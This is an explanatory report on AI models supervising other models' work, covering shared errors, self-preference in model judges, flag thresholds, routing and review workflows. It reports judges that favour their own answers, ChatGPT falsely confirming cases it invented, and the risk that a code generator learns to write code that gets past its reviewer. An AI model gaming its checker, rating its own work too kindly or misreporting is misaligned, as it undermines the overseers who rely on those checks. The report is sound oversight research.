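Models from different developers share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so picking the two best models doesn't guarantee that their mistakes will differ much.

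Kim and colleagues also used some of the models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. This made weaker models look more accurate than they were, because a judge approves a wrong answer when its own answer has the same mistake. The effect was especially strong for models from the judge's own company. In supervision, each wrongly approved answer would be an error the checker missed.

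A newer study, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), found even closer agreement. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, so an organisation that replaced its best model with the panel would have got worse results. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't show which one.

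Multiple-choice tests may exaggerate how often models share errors, because even models with little in common can pick the same tempting wrong option. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong option was. They compared 38 models on ten sets of questions and still found more shared failure than chance would explain.

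Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They collected the models' replies to 100 open-ended prompts and used file compression to compare each pair's replies, since text with similar patterns compresses better together. On a scale where 0 means no more shared failure than chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs with the most similar patterns averaged 0.167 and the least similar averaged 0.086. How much the replies differed in meaning made almost no difference to the average. This is useful evidence against choosing a second model because its answers differ in meaning from the first model's, but they did not test whether pairs chosen by this method work better as writer and reviewer.

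Shared errors also appear in longer work. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) revisits an old method for making software reliable, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote on each result. The method works best if the versions fail independently. The study used 23 models with five coding systems and three programming languages, and most failures fell into a few recurring families of bugs. Voting still beat a single program on average. This is compatible with the Colombian result, where voting did worse than the best model, not a typical one.

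*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the exact figure may not apply to current models.

### Models that favour their own work

A supervising model may also judge its own style of work too kindly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. Ansari and colleagues compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven models gave it. This prevents a model from appearing biased just because it writes good answers.

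All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of eight. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for the smaller Qwen model to 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Judges also favoured answers from their own developer's two models by 1.27 places, but this average includes the judge's own answers, so it doesn't show how a judge ranks its developer's other model.

Simple precautions did little to reduce the judges' bias toward their own answers. Showing them who had written each answer reduced it slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same questions. It was still 1.26 places when Ansari and colleagues removed the scoring criteria. Looking only at scores could also miss the bias. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than other judges did, by 0.75 points out of 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

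The study doesn't show whether the favoured answers were medically worse, because the physicians' review is incomplete. Ranking complete answers also differs from finding a defect in one. Earlier results were more mixed. *UDA* (2025) found that some judges rated their own answers up to 38% lower than other judges did, while some overrated theirs by up to 90%. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied models that read images as well as text, also found signs of favouritism within the Qwen family. A buyer should therefore measure the bias of the model it plans to use.

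Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested a setup closer to supervision. Six small models answered questions about medical images, and each model then judged in a new session whether an answer was correct. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers. To test whether the models were simply lenient, Jin and colleagues had each one judge wrong answers from all six without being told which model wrote them.

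Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than another model's. The odds were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high, even after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each author's errors were. At those odds, a judge that accepts half of another model's errors would accept about 70% to 90% of its own. These were small models judging difficult images, so the rates may not apply to a large model reviewing a business report. But starting a new session and hiding the author's name didn't remove the problem.

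### Does a different model catch more?

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 models on nine sets of problems. One model answered each problem, and a checker accepted or rejected the answer. The study measured the gain from checking as the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all the answers. For example, if 60% of all answers are right but 75% of the accepted ones are, the gain is 15 percentage points.

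Checking helped least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked those of another model family. The gain from checking another family shrank as the two models' answers became more alike, because the checker accepted more wrong answers. Stronger models tended to be worse at checking themselves and better at checking other families. Lu and colleagues suspect this is partly because newer models already check their work while they answer. Qwen3 models did so in 96% of their outputs, which left little for a second round to add.

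Checks helped most in mathematics and logic, where testing an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one. But a model checking a recalled fact without looking it up needs the same knowledge it would need to answer the question. Self-checking is therefore poorly suited to a report full of unsourced facts.

A different model also has to be capable enough to find the errors. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check difficult mathematical work by all three. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest checker, couldn't identify errors in the stronger models' work. GPT-5 was worse at finding errors in Gemini's answers than in its own, so checking with a different model doesn't always make errors easier to find.

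In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested reviews of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces, each with five planted defects. The reviewers were the same Claude model in a new session, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash.

One Claude review plus one GPT-5.4 review found 56.7% of the defects, while two Claude reviews found 42.7%. The gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing developers, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than Claude at reviewing Claude's work.

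The best single reviewer depended on the material. Song measured performance with F1, a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall. On code, Claude scored 40.7 and GPT-5.4 scored 37.2. On the tutorials, GPT-5.4 scored 42.1 and Claude scored 24.5, below both Gemini models. Song did not test these differences for statistical significance.

All of Song's figures are best treated as provisional. The paper has a single author, the material was in Korean, and software matched the reviewers' comments to the seeded defects, but no person checked the matches. The number of defects Claude found ranged from 29 to 56 across its three runs. According to Song's logs, Claude also inserted the defects, by changing work it had already written. The defects were therefore unlikely to reflect Claude's own false beliefs, which are the errors a different model should be most helpful in catching.

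A different model also introduces its own factual errors. Song attributed 9.4% of the other models' false alarms to gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. In most of these cases, the reviewer flagged a feature or tool as nonexistent. For example, a reviewer trained last year may flag a correct reference to software released last month. The 9.4% figure is rough because it comes from a keyword search.

An organisation can run both models if it can handle the extra checks and false alarms. In the running example, the pair would catch between 60 and 72 of the 80 defects, depending on how many defects both models miss. If the models missed defects independently within each group, they would catch about 66. Song's pairs found fewer defects than they would have if their misses were independent, so the result is likely to be towards the lower end of the range.

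If the supervising model also rewrites the draft, a model that finds more defects may still be the worse choice if its repairs break working code. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a study of Claude reviewing Codex and Codex reviewing Claude, measures whether the final program is more correct than the original, and counts repairs and newly introduced faults separately.

### The objection that this is not supervision

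Some critics argue that one language model can't supervise another at all. In RTInsights' *Every Powerful System Has a Supervisor. AI Doesn’t. Should It?* (2026), Charles Yeomans, chief executive of the technology company Atombeam, compares supervision with air traffic control, where the controller has different information from the pilot and fails in different ways. He writes that an AI's supervisor "cannot be another LLM" because two models trained on much the same internet text will make related mistakes, which makes their agreement weak evidence that an answer is true. His example is a lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether the court cases it had cited were real. ChatGPT said they were, although it had invented them.

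TechRadar's *AI can’t mark its own homework*, by the chief executive of T-Plan, applies a milder version of the argument to software. If a model misunderstands what a customer wants, it may write the wrong program and then write tests based on the same misunderstanding. The wrong program would then pass its tests. The article accepts using AI to write tests, but not as the only judge of the result. Both writers offer commentary rather than experiments, and T-Plan sells testing software, so its chief executive has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

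Their premise is largely correct. The studies of shared errors support it, and so do some people who want to automate review. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that coding agents can replace human inspection, concedes that a reviewer from the same model family may miss the weaknesses the family tends to produce. Its main remedy for missed defects is to require agreement among several agents, possibly with different models and prompts, but this helps only with errors the agents don't share.

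However, a check can still be useful when the checker shares errors with the generator. OpenAI's code generator and code reviewer are a demanding test case because they are the same underlying model given different tasks. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. Even at the lower rate, the reviewer found many problems that people thought worth fixing.

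Trębacz and colleagues also admit they have no clean, direct measure of whether the reviewer keeps a real advantage over the generator. The 46% and 53% figures cover only comments the reviewer made, so they don't fall when the reviewer misses a bug because it shares the generator's false belief. People may also respond differently to comments on code they wrote themselves and comments on code they asked Codex to write.

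The test of computing budgets described earlier gives more reason for caution. The reviewer consistently found a smaller share of the known problems in AI-written code than in human-written code, and that share fell faster for AI-written code as the budget shrank. Trębacz and colleagues suggest that AI-written code may be harder to verify. Errors shared by the reviewer and the model that wrote the code could also contribute, and the test can't separate the two explanations. An earlier review model had raised all the known problems, so the test also can't detect problems that both generations of reviewer miss.

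OpenAI trains the reviewer to apply the same standards whether a person or an AI wrote the code. But Trębacz and colleagues warn that using one model for both tasks carries another risk, because the generator may learn to write code that gets past the reviewer. A reviewer from another developer would reduce this risk to the extent that it looks for different signs of trouble.

### Separate evidence, tools and instructions

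Yeomans's example of the lawyer also suggests a partial answer to his objection. If a second session of ChatGPT had searched a court database for the cases instead of answering from memory, it would have found no record of them. The same model would have been checking against a source that doesn't contain its false beliefs. It could still have misread a search result, so the check wouldn't have been fully independent.

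Tieman and Markou argue for comparing complete systems, including their instructions, memory and tools, rather than models alone. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a checker can improve on the work of an identical model:

- It can compare several drafts and investigate where they disagree.
- It can concentrate on one claim instead of the whole task.
- It can look up a source or repeat a calculation that the writer skipped.
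- It can follow checking procedures that people wrote or that developers learned from earlier failures.

The last of these can expose an omission that every draft shares, which a comparison of drafts cannot do.

Asking the same question again is a much weaker form of independence. When Jin and colleagues asked a model to solve a problem again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. They got better results from a narrower check called MirageCheck, which uses the same model throughout:

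1. The model answers the question again without seeing the original answer. If the answers differ, it writes a neutral question about the visible detail that would decide between them.
2. A new session looks at the image and answers only that question, without seeing either of the competing answers.
3. The model decides which answer the recorded observation supports. The original answer stands only if the observation supports it.

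For example, if one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the second step is to ask only where the shadow is. MirageCheck's rate of accepting wrong answers was 14.6 percentage points lower than that of the best method that only hid the original answer. Such checks can also reject good work. In an earlier version of the test, the model withdrew approval from 23.9% of the wrong answers it had accepted and 12.1% of the correct ones.

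New instructions help most when they add information. OpenAI's reviewer found a larger share of the required defects with Srikanth's local rules because the rules described company practices that it had no other information about. But general scoring criteria did not reduce self-preference in the medical study. Song also tried withholding the original request so that the reviewer would judge the work without being told the author's aim. Without the request, the two Gemini models scored slightly higher but GPT-5.4 did not, and Song did not test the differences statistically. Withholding the request also prevents the reviewer from detecting that a report answers the wrong question.

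Better evidence can sometimes make up for using the same model. In the running example, suppose the organisation gives its original model a good search tool and tells it to look up every unsourced fact. If the model then catches 50% of the false beliefs instead of 20%, it finds 20 of them rather than 8. With the 36 slips, that makes 56 defects, as many as the different model caught without the tool.

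## Deciding when a flag is worth raising

A supervising model usually finds more possible defects than it should report. For example, it might have high confidence that a failure rate is wrong, less confidence that a price is out of date, and very little that a date is wrong. Someone has to choose the *threshold*, which is the level of confidence or severity above which the model raises a flag.

### Why higher recall usually means lower precision

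Suppose the organisation in the running example tries three thresholds on its 1,000 reports, 80 of which are defective. The middle row repeats the earlier figures, and all three rows are invented.

| Threshold | Flags | Correct | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 32 | 8 | 40% | 80% |
| Middle | 102 | 56 | 46 | 70% | 55% |
| Lax | 250 | 72 | 178 | 90% | 29% |

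Lowering the threshold adds lower-confidence flags, and more of these are wrong. Moving from strict to middle adds 62 flags, of which 24 are correct (39%). Moving from middle to lax adds another 148, of which only 16 are correct (11%). Average precision across all flags at the lax threshold is 29%, which makes those last 148 look more reliable than they are.

The threshold can be set with written instructions instead of a number. Trębacz and colleagues move OpenAI's code reviewer along the same curve with instructions that range from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to sharing as many findings as possible. Changes in wording can also move the threshold by accident. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested models that look for fabricated citations and found that rewording the prompt changed the same model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points.

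*CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of an AI code reviewer on 174 pull requests from established open-source projects, each with a known bug. One version read each change once, and the other then had to look again for bugs it had missed. With GPT-5.2, the second look raised recall from 27.0% to 32.8%, but the ratio of useful comments to worthless ones fell from 5.11 to 1.95. That works out to ten more bugs found and about 160 more comments that were wrong, irrelevant or trivial. The smaller GPT-5-mini ended up with more worthless comments than useful ones.

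Precision in the narrow sense, the share of all comments that identified the known bug, rose from 3.6% to 5.1% with GPT-5.2. The reviewer made fewer comments overall after the second look, mainly because it made fewer valid suggestions about other issues. Both percentages are low partly because only one bug counted in each pull request. The counts also depend on how another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the comments.

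High recall means little without the false-alarm rate, since a program that flags everything has 100% recall. In *FinVerBench* (2026), a test of models that check financial statements, twelve of fourteen runs caught at least 87% of the detectable errors in one sample. But nine of the fourteen also flagged 95–100% of the clean statements, because they could not distinguish real errors from the discrepancies expected in real accounts.

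A low false-alarm rate can mislead in the same way. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) found that three models raised fewer false alarms when their context included an earlier round of checking and repair. They also caught fewer of the incorrect solutions, by 0.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The paper concludes that the models had become more lenient but not detectably better at telling good work from bad. Leniency helped in that case because about four in five of the original false alarms were fabrications. Still, an organisation that checks one report after another in the same session may be changing the checker's threshold for raising a flag without knowing it.

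### What a flag is worth

OpenAI chose precision for its deployed reviewer because, as the first section explained, people bypass a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues put the choice into an expression for the value of a flag:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human verification − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The benefit of a correct flag is what the organisation avoids by catching the defect now. Someone has to verify the flag whether it is right or wrong, so the effort of verifying it is not weighted by the probability that the flag is right. The harm of a false alarm is the damage a wrong flag does beyond that effort, such as prompting a needless change to a correct report.

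Write P for the probability that the flag is correct, S for the saving, V for verification and F for the false alarm. The flag is worth raising when its value is above zero:

- P × S − V − (1 − P) × F > 0
- P × (S + F) > V + F
- P > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose a defect would take an hour to sort out later (S = 60), a flag takes five minutes to verify (V = 5) and a false alarm loses another ten minutes (F = 10). The break-even probability is 15 ÷ 70, or 21%, so the supervising model should raise any flag more likely than that to be right, even if it is probably wrong. If the defect would take only ten minutes to sort out, the break-even rises to 15 ÷ 20, or 75%.

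If a defect would waste less time than checking the flag takes, no level of confidence justifies raising it. With S = 3, the formula gives a required confidence of 15 ÷ 13, or 115%, so even a flag that is certain to be correct wastes time. This is why Trębacz and colleagues say that a technically correct comment can have negative value, such as one pointing out a typo in a comment in someone's personal research notebook.

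The table below applies the expression to the three thresholds, with V = 5 and F = 10. Each entry is the total value of the flags, in minutes.

| Saving per defect | Break-even | Strict | Middle | Lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 75% | 40 | −410 | −2,310 |
| 60 minutes | 21% | 1,640 | 2,390 | 1,290 |
| 600 minutes | 2.5% | 18,920 | 32,630 | 40,170 |

Each row has a different best threshold, so using one threshold for all defects is a mistake. The hospital's supervising model should need much more confidence to query a clumsy sentence than to query a failure rate that a purchase depends on. The organisation can set a break-even for each level of severity, correct the model's confidence against past results, and then compare the two. OpenAI's reviewer applies a crude version of this on GitHub, where it shows only the two most serious categories. Trębacz and colleagues also let teams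 change the balance through their own instructions, for all or part of a project.

The weak point of the expression is F, which is hard to measure and probably isn't constant. A reader loses a few minutes to the first false alarm of the week, but by the thirtieth she may stop opening flags and so miss the correct ones too. In the running example, the lax threshold finds 72 defects and the middle one finds 56. If getting 250 flags from the lax threshold leads people to skip a quarter of them at random, they will see only 54 of the defects, fewer than if they had opened every flag from the middle threshold.

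That is a good argument for precision, but it depends on how many flags people skip. Trębacz and colleagues don't report comparing how people behave at different thresholds, and they call their own balance an "opinionated guess".

### When defects become rare

The value of a flag also depends on the base rate. The first section showed that a better primary model can lower the precision of an unchanged supervising model. The general formula is:

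precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

The table below uses the running example's recall of 70% and false alarms on 5% of sound reports. The last column assumes that each defect caught saves an hour and that V and F are the same as before.

| Defective reports in 1,000 | Correct flags | False alarms | Precision | Value in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
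| 80 (8%) | 56 | 46 | 55% | 2,390 |
| 20 (2%) | 14 | 49 | 22% | 35 |
| 10 (1%) | 7 | 50 | 12% | −365 |

A supervising model that saved about 40 hours with the old primary model loses about six hours with the best one. It will seem to its users to have got worse. To restore the original precision at a base rate of 1%, the organisation would have to cut false alarms from 5% of sound reports to about 0.6%. A stricter threshold might do that, but it would also miss more of the ten remaining defects. The supervising model may do even worse than the table shows, because Garland and Berger's translation results suggest that the defects left by a better primary model are harder to detect.

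Kim, Brendel and Reizinger found the same effect in citation checking. On their main test set, 54% of the references were fabricated or wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of those and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the valid ones, so about 92% of its flags were correct. But the researchers consider 2% a realistic share of bad references in papers submitted to a conference. At that rate, only about 16% of Gemini's flags would be correct, so the test-set figure alone would mislead a buyer. No other independent tool did better. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the bad references but also flagged 16.1% of the valid ones, so about 10% of its flags would be correct at the 2% rate.

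False alarms also do harm in this setting. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger point out that each flag is an accusation against a named author, so they recommend treating it as a reason for a person to investigate, not as a finding.

Giving Sonnet search tools made false alarms more common, raising the rate from 12.7% in an earlier run to 43.1% when it could make up to five database look-ups per reference. Its recall reached 99.0%, but it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no record of it, and every database lacks some real papers. OpenAI's reviewer raised fewer false alarms when it received more evidence, so the effect probably depends on how the model uses the evidence. Not finding a source is weak grounds for a flag unless several good searches have failed.

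A second stage can help. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger had a rule-based program settle the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to Sonnet. Together, the program and Sonnet caught 99.0% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. The researchers developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper bound. Even at those rates, if 2% of references were bad, about two flags in three would be wrong.

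Hospitals face similar odds when they check radiology reports, few of which contain errors. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework for Precise and Efficient Radiology Report* (2025) compared three language-model setups of increasing complexity. Precision, the share of flags that were real errors, rose from 6.3% with the simplest setup to 15.9% with the most complex, while the number of real errors detected did not change significantly. The extra computation left radiologists with fewer false alarms to investigate.

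### When a miss is very costly

OpenAI's preference for precision suits ordinary code review, where tests or later users may still reveal a missed bug and an engineer can usually repair it. It is less suited to checking discharge letters, because a patient may take a wrong drug dose before anyone notices the error.

Suppose a hospital values the prevention of one serious dosing error at 100 hours of staff time, which is surely too little. With S = 6,000 minutes and the other values unchanged, the break-even is 15 ÷ 6,010, or 0.25%. The supervising model should therefore raise a flag even if 399 out of 400 such flags are wrong. The same expression that favoured leaving typing errors unflagged in OpenAI's case now favours recall almost without limit. Pereira and colleagues similarly prefer their noisier code reviewer for security-critical audits.

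With a break-even point this low, the hospital may not need a threshold at all. If a pharmacist can check a dose in five minutes, and the check prevents 6,000 minutes of harm whenever the dose is wrong, checking every dose is worthwhile as long as more than one in 1,200 is wrong. Routine checks also avoid some of the damage from false alarms, because the pharmacist expects most doses to be right. The supervising model can still help by finding the relevant page of the patient's record.

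*Grading the Graders* (2026) bases the strength of a check on how serious unnoticed errors would be. It accepts a model's check of its own work for a low-stakes draft summary but not for a discharge summary. If errors would be serious and no reliable automatic test exists for the property being checked, the paper calls for human review and clear labeling of the remaining risk.

Many organisations will find it hard to put a price on a patient's injury. They can instead set a limit on misses, then look for the way to meet it that requires the least review. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes this approach for scientific problems where a model filters candidate solutions before experts read them, and the worst mistake is to discard a rare valid one. It first limits the share of valid solutions that the model may reject, then tries to reduce the number that experts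 must read. A hospital could likewise let its supervising model miss at most 1% of dosing errors, and choose the setting that meets this limit with the fewest flags. If every setting that meets the limit flags nearly everything, the model isn't good enough to reduce the pharmacists' work.

### Predicting when the primary model is wrong

Sometimes an organisation needs to know only which outputs a person should review. Choosing them is called *routing*. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies routing in content moderation, where a model decides whether a post or video breaks a rule. The researchers come from the Technion, Reichman University and Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable content. Zefr would want to use human moderators sparingly because, although they do better than AI, they cost 40 times more (The Register, *Humans make better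 content cops than AI, but cost 40x more*, 2025).

Their system works in three steps:

1. The primary model answers yes or no, or says that it can't decide. If it can't decide, it states whether the evidence is insufficient or the rule is unclear.
2. A small statistical model estimates the probability that this answer is correct. It is a ridge regression, which adds up weighted signals: the probabilities that the primary model gave to the possible answers, its stated confidence, and whether it was undecided.
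3. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the case goes to a person. Otherwise the answer stands.

Bachar and colleagues chose the threshold by cost. They calculated the cost of a review from the reviewer's time and wages, and the cost of an error from the business Zefr would expect to lose when customers left. A review cost about 64% as much as an error. In the terms used above, V is 0.64 × S, and F is zero because a reviewer who confirms a correct answer does no further damage. A referral therefore saves money only if the answer is more than 64% likely to be wrong, even if the reviewer never makes a mistake.

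They tested nine primary models, including GPT-4o and several small Gemini models that are now old. On English texts with GPT-4o mini as the primary model, the system referred 148 of about 900 cases to people. The best simple rule, which looked only at the gap between the two most probable answers, referred 331. The system had an F1 score of 94%, compared with 81% for that rule. This score measures how well each method predicts whether the primary model is right, so 94% is not the accuracy of the moderation itself.

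The study reports that costs fell 71%, from $132 with the simple rule to $38. It also reports a cost of $127 for trusting the primary model every time, but that figure isn't comparable with the $38. The study's formula charges for each error that gets through and subtracts the cost of each error that a reviewer catches, so it understates the cost of routing.

A rough reconstruction from the published scores suggests that the routing saved little. About 100 of the 148 referred cases seem to have been errors. Each review cost 64% as much as an error, so the 148 reviews cost as much as about 95 errors, and the system would have done only slightly better than trusting the primary model throughout. The simple rule caught perhaps 115 errors, but its 331 reviews cost as much as 212 errors. At these costs, the more precise method is clearly better. If an error cost twenty times as much, the simple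 rule would be better at the same settings, because it catches more errors.

Results on 1,500 short videos in 12 languages were less consistent. With GPT-4o mini, referrals fell from 107 to 80 in a test of about 300 cases, but the system helped little or not at all with the Qwen and Llama models. With Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it referred only 20 cases in a test with 45 errors, so it missed at least 25.

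The small model doesn't see the post or video. It relies on signs of uncertainty in the primary model's answer, so it will tend to pass confident errors. A supervising model that reads the work and its sources can catch some of these errors, at a higher cost per check. Bachar and colleagues also assume in their costs that reviewers correct every error they see. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), the source of the videos, found that people were more accurate than every model it tested, but people can still make mistakes.

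When the primary model can't decide, the reason also helps determine who should act. Bachar and colleagues suggest sending cases with insufficient evidence to senior reviewers. If the rule is unclear, they suggest updating the guidelines or retraining the model, since reviewing such cases one at a time wouldn't fix the cause.

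## Fitting the check into an organisation's review workflow

A flag has no effect until someone acts on it. Before an organisation turns on a supervising model, it therefore has to decide what happens to a draft after the check and who answers for the result. The hospital from the earlier example could do this in seven steps:

1. List the kinds of work the primary model produces, and the harm a defect in each would do. The hospital lists a staff newsletter, purchasing reports and discharge letters. It also notes how soon someone would notice a defect and whether anyone could undo the harm.
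2. Choose where the check sits. It can run before the person who asked for the work sees the draft, before a colleague reviews it, or just before it leaves the organisation.
3. Decide what the supervising model may do with a draft: comment on it, rewrite it, block it or send it to a person.
4. Name the person who handles the flags, a deputy and a deadline. The rule must also say whether the work goes out if nobody has dealt with a flag in time.
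5. Provide for disputes. An analyst may dismiss a minor flag herself, but someone who did not commission the report should decide about a severe one. Nobody should rerun the check until the flag disappears, because verdicts vary between runs and a later one may miss a real defect by chance.
6. Record each flag with the draft, the evidence, the version of the model and its instructions, and the decision. The record also needs the name of the person who decided and the reason. Without these decisions, the hospital can't calculate precision or correct the model's confidence.
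7. Decide what happens when the check is unavailable. The work can wait, go to a person or go out with a label that says nobody has checked it.

The hospital's answers might look like this:

| Output | What the model may do | Who handles flags | Deadline | If the check is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff newsletter | Rewrite, with changes visible | The editor | Before publication | Publish after the editor's usual reading |
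| Purchasing report | Comment | The analyst, and the head of purchasing for severe disputes | Before the purchasing committee meets | Wait a day, then ask a colleague to read it |
| Discharge letter | Send every dose to a pharmacist, with the relevant record | The pharmacist, and the senior doctor for disputes | Before the patient leaves | The pharmacist finds the records and checks the doses without help |

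A check can also fail without anyone noticing. The developer's service may be down, the report may be too long, or the model may be unable to open a cited file. If the software then shows no flags, the analyst sees the same thing she would see after a clean review. The screen should distinguish "checked, no flags" from "not checked", and list any sources the model couldn't open.

Where the check sits in the workflow affects who does the work. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 developers at a large software company and a survey of 2,590. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty in keeping up with the volume of pull requests. This is only a correlation, and overloaded teams may be more likely to adopt AI review. But developers found moving review work to the code's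 author and the author's tools among the most helpful strategies. Newman and colleagues recommend that authors revise their code with an AI reviewer before they submit it.

In the hospital, the analyst would deal with the flags before a colleague reads the report, so the colleague doesn't spend time on errors the model has already found. However, an analyst with a deadline has a reason to dismiss flags on her own report, so a second person needs to review the severe ones.

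### Comment, rewrite, block or route

The third step gives the supervising model one of four powers, and each tends to fail in its own way.

| Power | Advantage | Characteristic failure |
|---|---|---|
| Comment beside the work | The user sees the evidence and makes the decision | The user ignores the comment |
| Rewrite before delivery | The user has nothing to correct | A wrong change enters the text unnoticed |
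| Block | Work with a detected defect can't go out | Sound work gets stuck, and people find a way round the block |
| Route to a person | People spend their time on the doubtful cases | The queue grows, and nobody reads the cases the model passes |

In the running example, the supervising model raises 102 flags on 1,000 reports, and 46 of them are wrong. If the model can only comment, readers lose a few minutes on each wrong flag. Anthropic's code reviewer can likewise comment on a change but cannot approve it. But an analyst can forward a report without opening the flags. The hospital could require her to answer each severe flag before sending the report, although this is already a mild form of block.

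If the model rewrites the drafts instead, it changes 46 sound reports. Suppose one in ten of those changes introduces an error. Even if the model repairs all 56 defective reports it caught, about 29 will go out defective: the 24 it missed and about five it damaged. That is still far fewer than the 80 that would go out without a check. Rewriting may also be the only practical choice at very high volumes. PYMNTS's *Wayfair Uses AI to Catch and Correct Bad Product Listings* (2026) reports that the furniture retailer lets an AI system correct details automatically in a catalogue of about 30 million items.

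Blocking would hold up the 46 sound reports until someone released them. It works best for serious defects with a clear test, such as a discharge letter that names the wrong patient. Cloud software already supports blocking. In *GENSEC02-BP01 Implement guardrails to mitigate harmful or incorrect model responses*, AWS tells organisations to write a message that users see in place of a blocked response, and also describes sending responses to a person for full review. If nobody is available to release a sound report, staff may paste its text into an email, and the hospital then loses both the check and the record.

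Routing gives a person the whole case and the authority to decide. It fails if the hospital routes more cases than that person can read, because a report in an unattended queue is held up just as a blocked one is. None of the four powers helps with the 24 defective reports that the model doesn't flag.

An organisation can give the checking model different powers for different kinds of error. For example, a hospital's model could correct spelling itself, comment on doubtful prices and block a letter with the wrong patient's name.

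### Rewriting: Microsoft's Critique

Microsoft's Critique, which the company announced on 30 March 2026, rewrites the draft before the user sees it. Claude reviews GPT's report against a rubric. gauravanand (2026), in *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher*, lists three main concerns:

- Are the sources reputable, verifiable and suited to the subject?
- Does the report fully answer the request, with relevant insights?
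- Does every key claim have a reliable source and a precise citation?

Claude then produces an improved report, which the user receives. Microsoft intends it to strengthen the report without becoming a second author.

Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, which has 100 research tasks in ten fields. The score of 57.4 mentioned earlier was 7.0 points above that of the best system in the benchmark's original paper, Perplexity's Deep Research with Claude Opus 4.6. This compares two whole products, which may also differ in how they search and write. A comparison with Microsoft's own Researcher using a single model says more about the review step:

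| Dimension | Gain from Critique, in points |
|---|---|
| Breadth and depth of analysis | 3.33 |
| Presentation | 3.04 |
| Factual accuracy | 2.58 |

The quality of citations also improved, and all four gains were statistically significant. The gains were also significant in eight of the ten fields, but not for academic questions or searches for a hard-to-find fact. Microsoft ran each task five times, so these averages are unlikely to be the result of a few unusually good reports.

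But Microsoft was testing its own product, with another model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, grading the reports. gauravanand notes that GPT-5.2 was the strictest of the three judges in the DRACO paper, but a strict judge can still prefer a certain style. Critique also uses more computation per report than Researcher does with one model. Microsoft reports no control in which GPT used the same extra computation to revise its own draft, so some or all of the gain may come from a second pass by any capable model. The average also doesn't show how many reports got worse.

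The largest gain was in breadth and depth, which suggests that Claude adds analysis as well as checking what GPT wrote. Microsoft doesn't describe a third model that checks these additions, so a false statement in them would reach the user without the review that GPT's text received.

The user may also never learn what was wrong with the draft, because Microsoft's description doesn't mention a list of changes. If Critique had corrected the failure rate in the refrigerator report from 1% to 11%, the analyst would have the right figure but wouldn't know that GPT had misread the test report, so she would have no particular reason to check the other figures GPT took from it. Her hospital couldn't count GPT's errors or Claude's wrong corrections either. An organisation that builds its own rewriting system can avoid these problems by keeping both versions and showing each change with its reason.

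In Microsoft's alternative, called Council, a GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report. A third model then summarises where the reports agree, where they differ and what each one adds. This leaves disagreements visible but gives the user much more to read.

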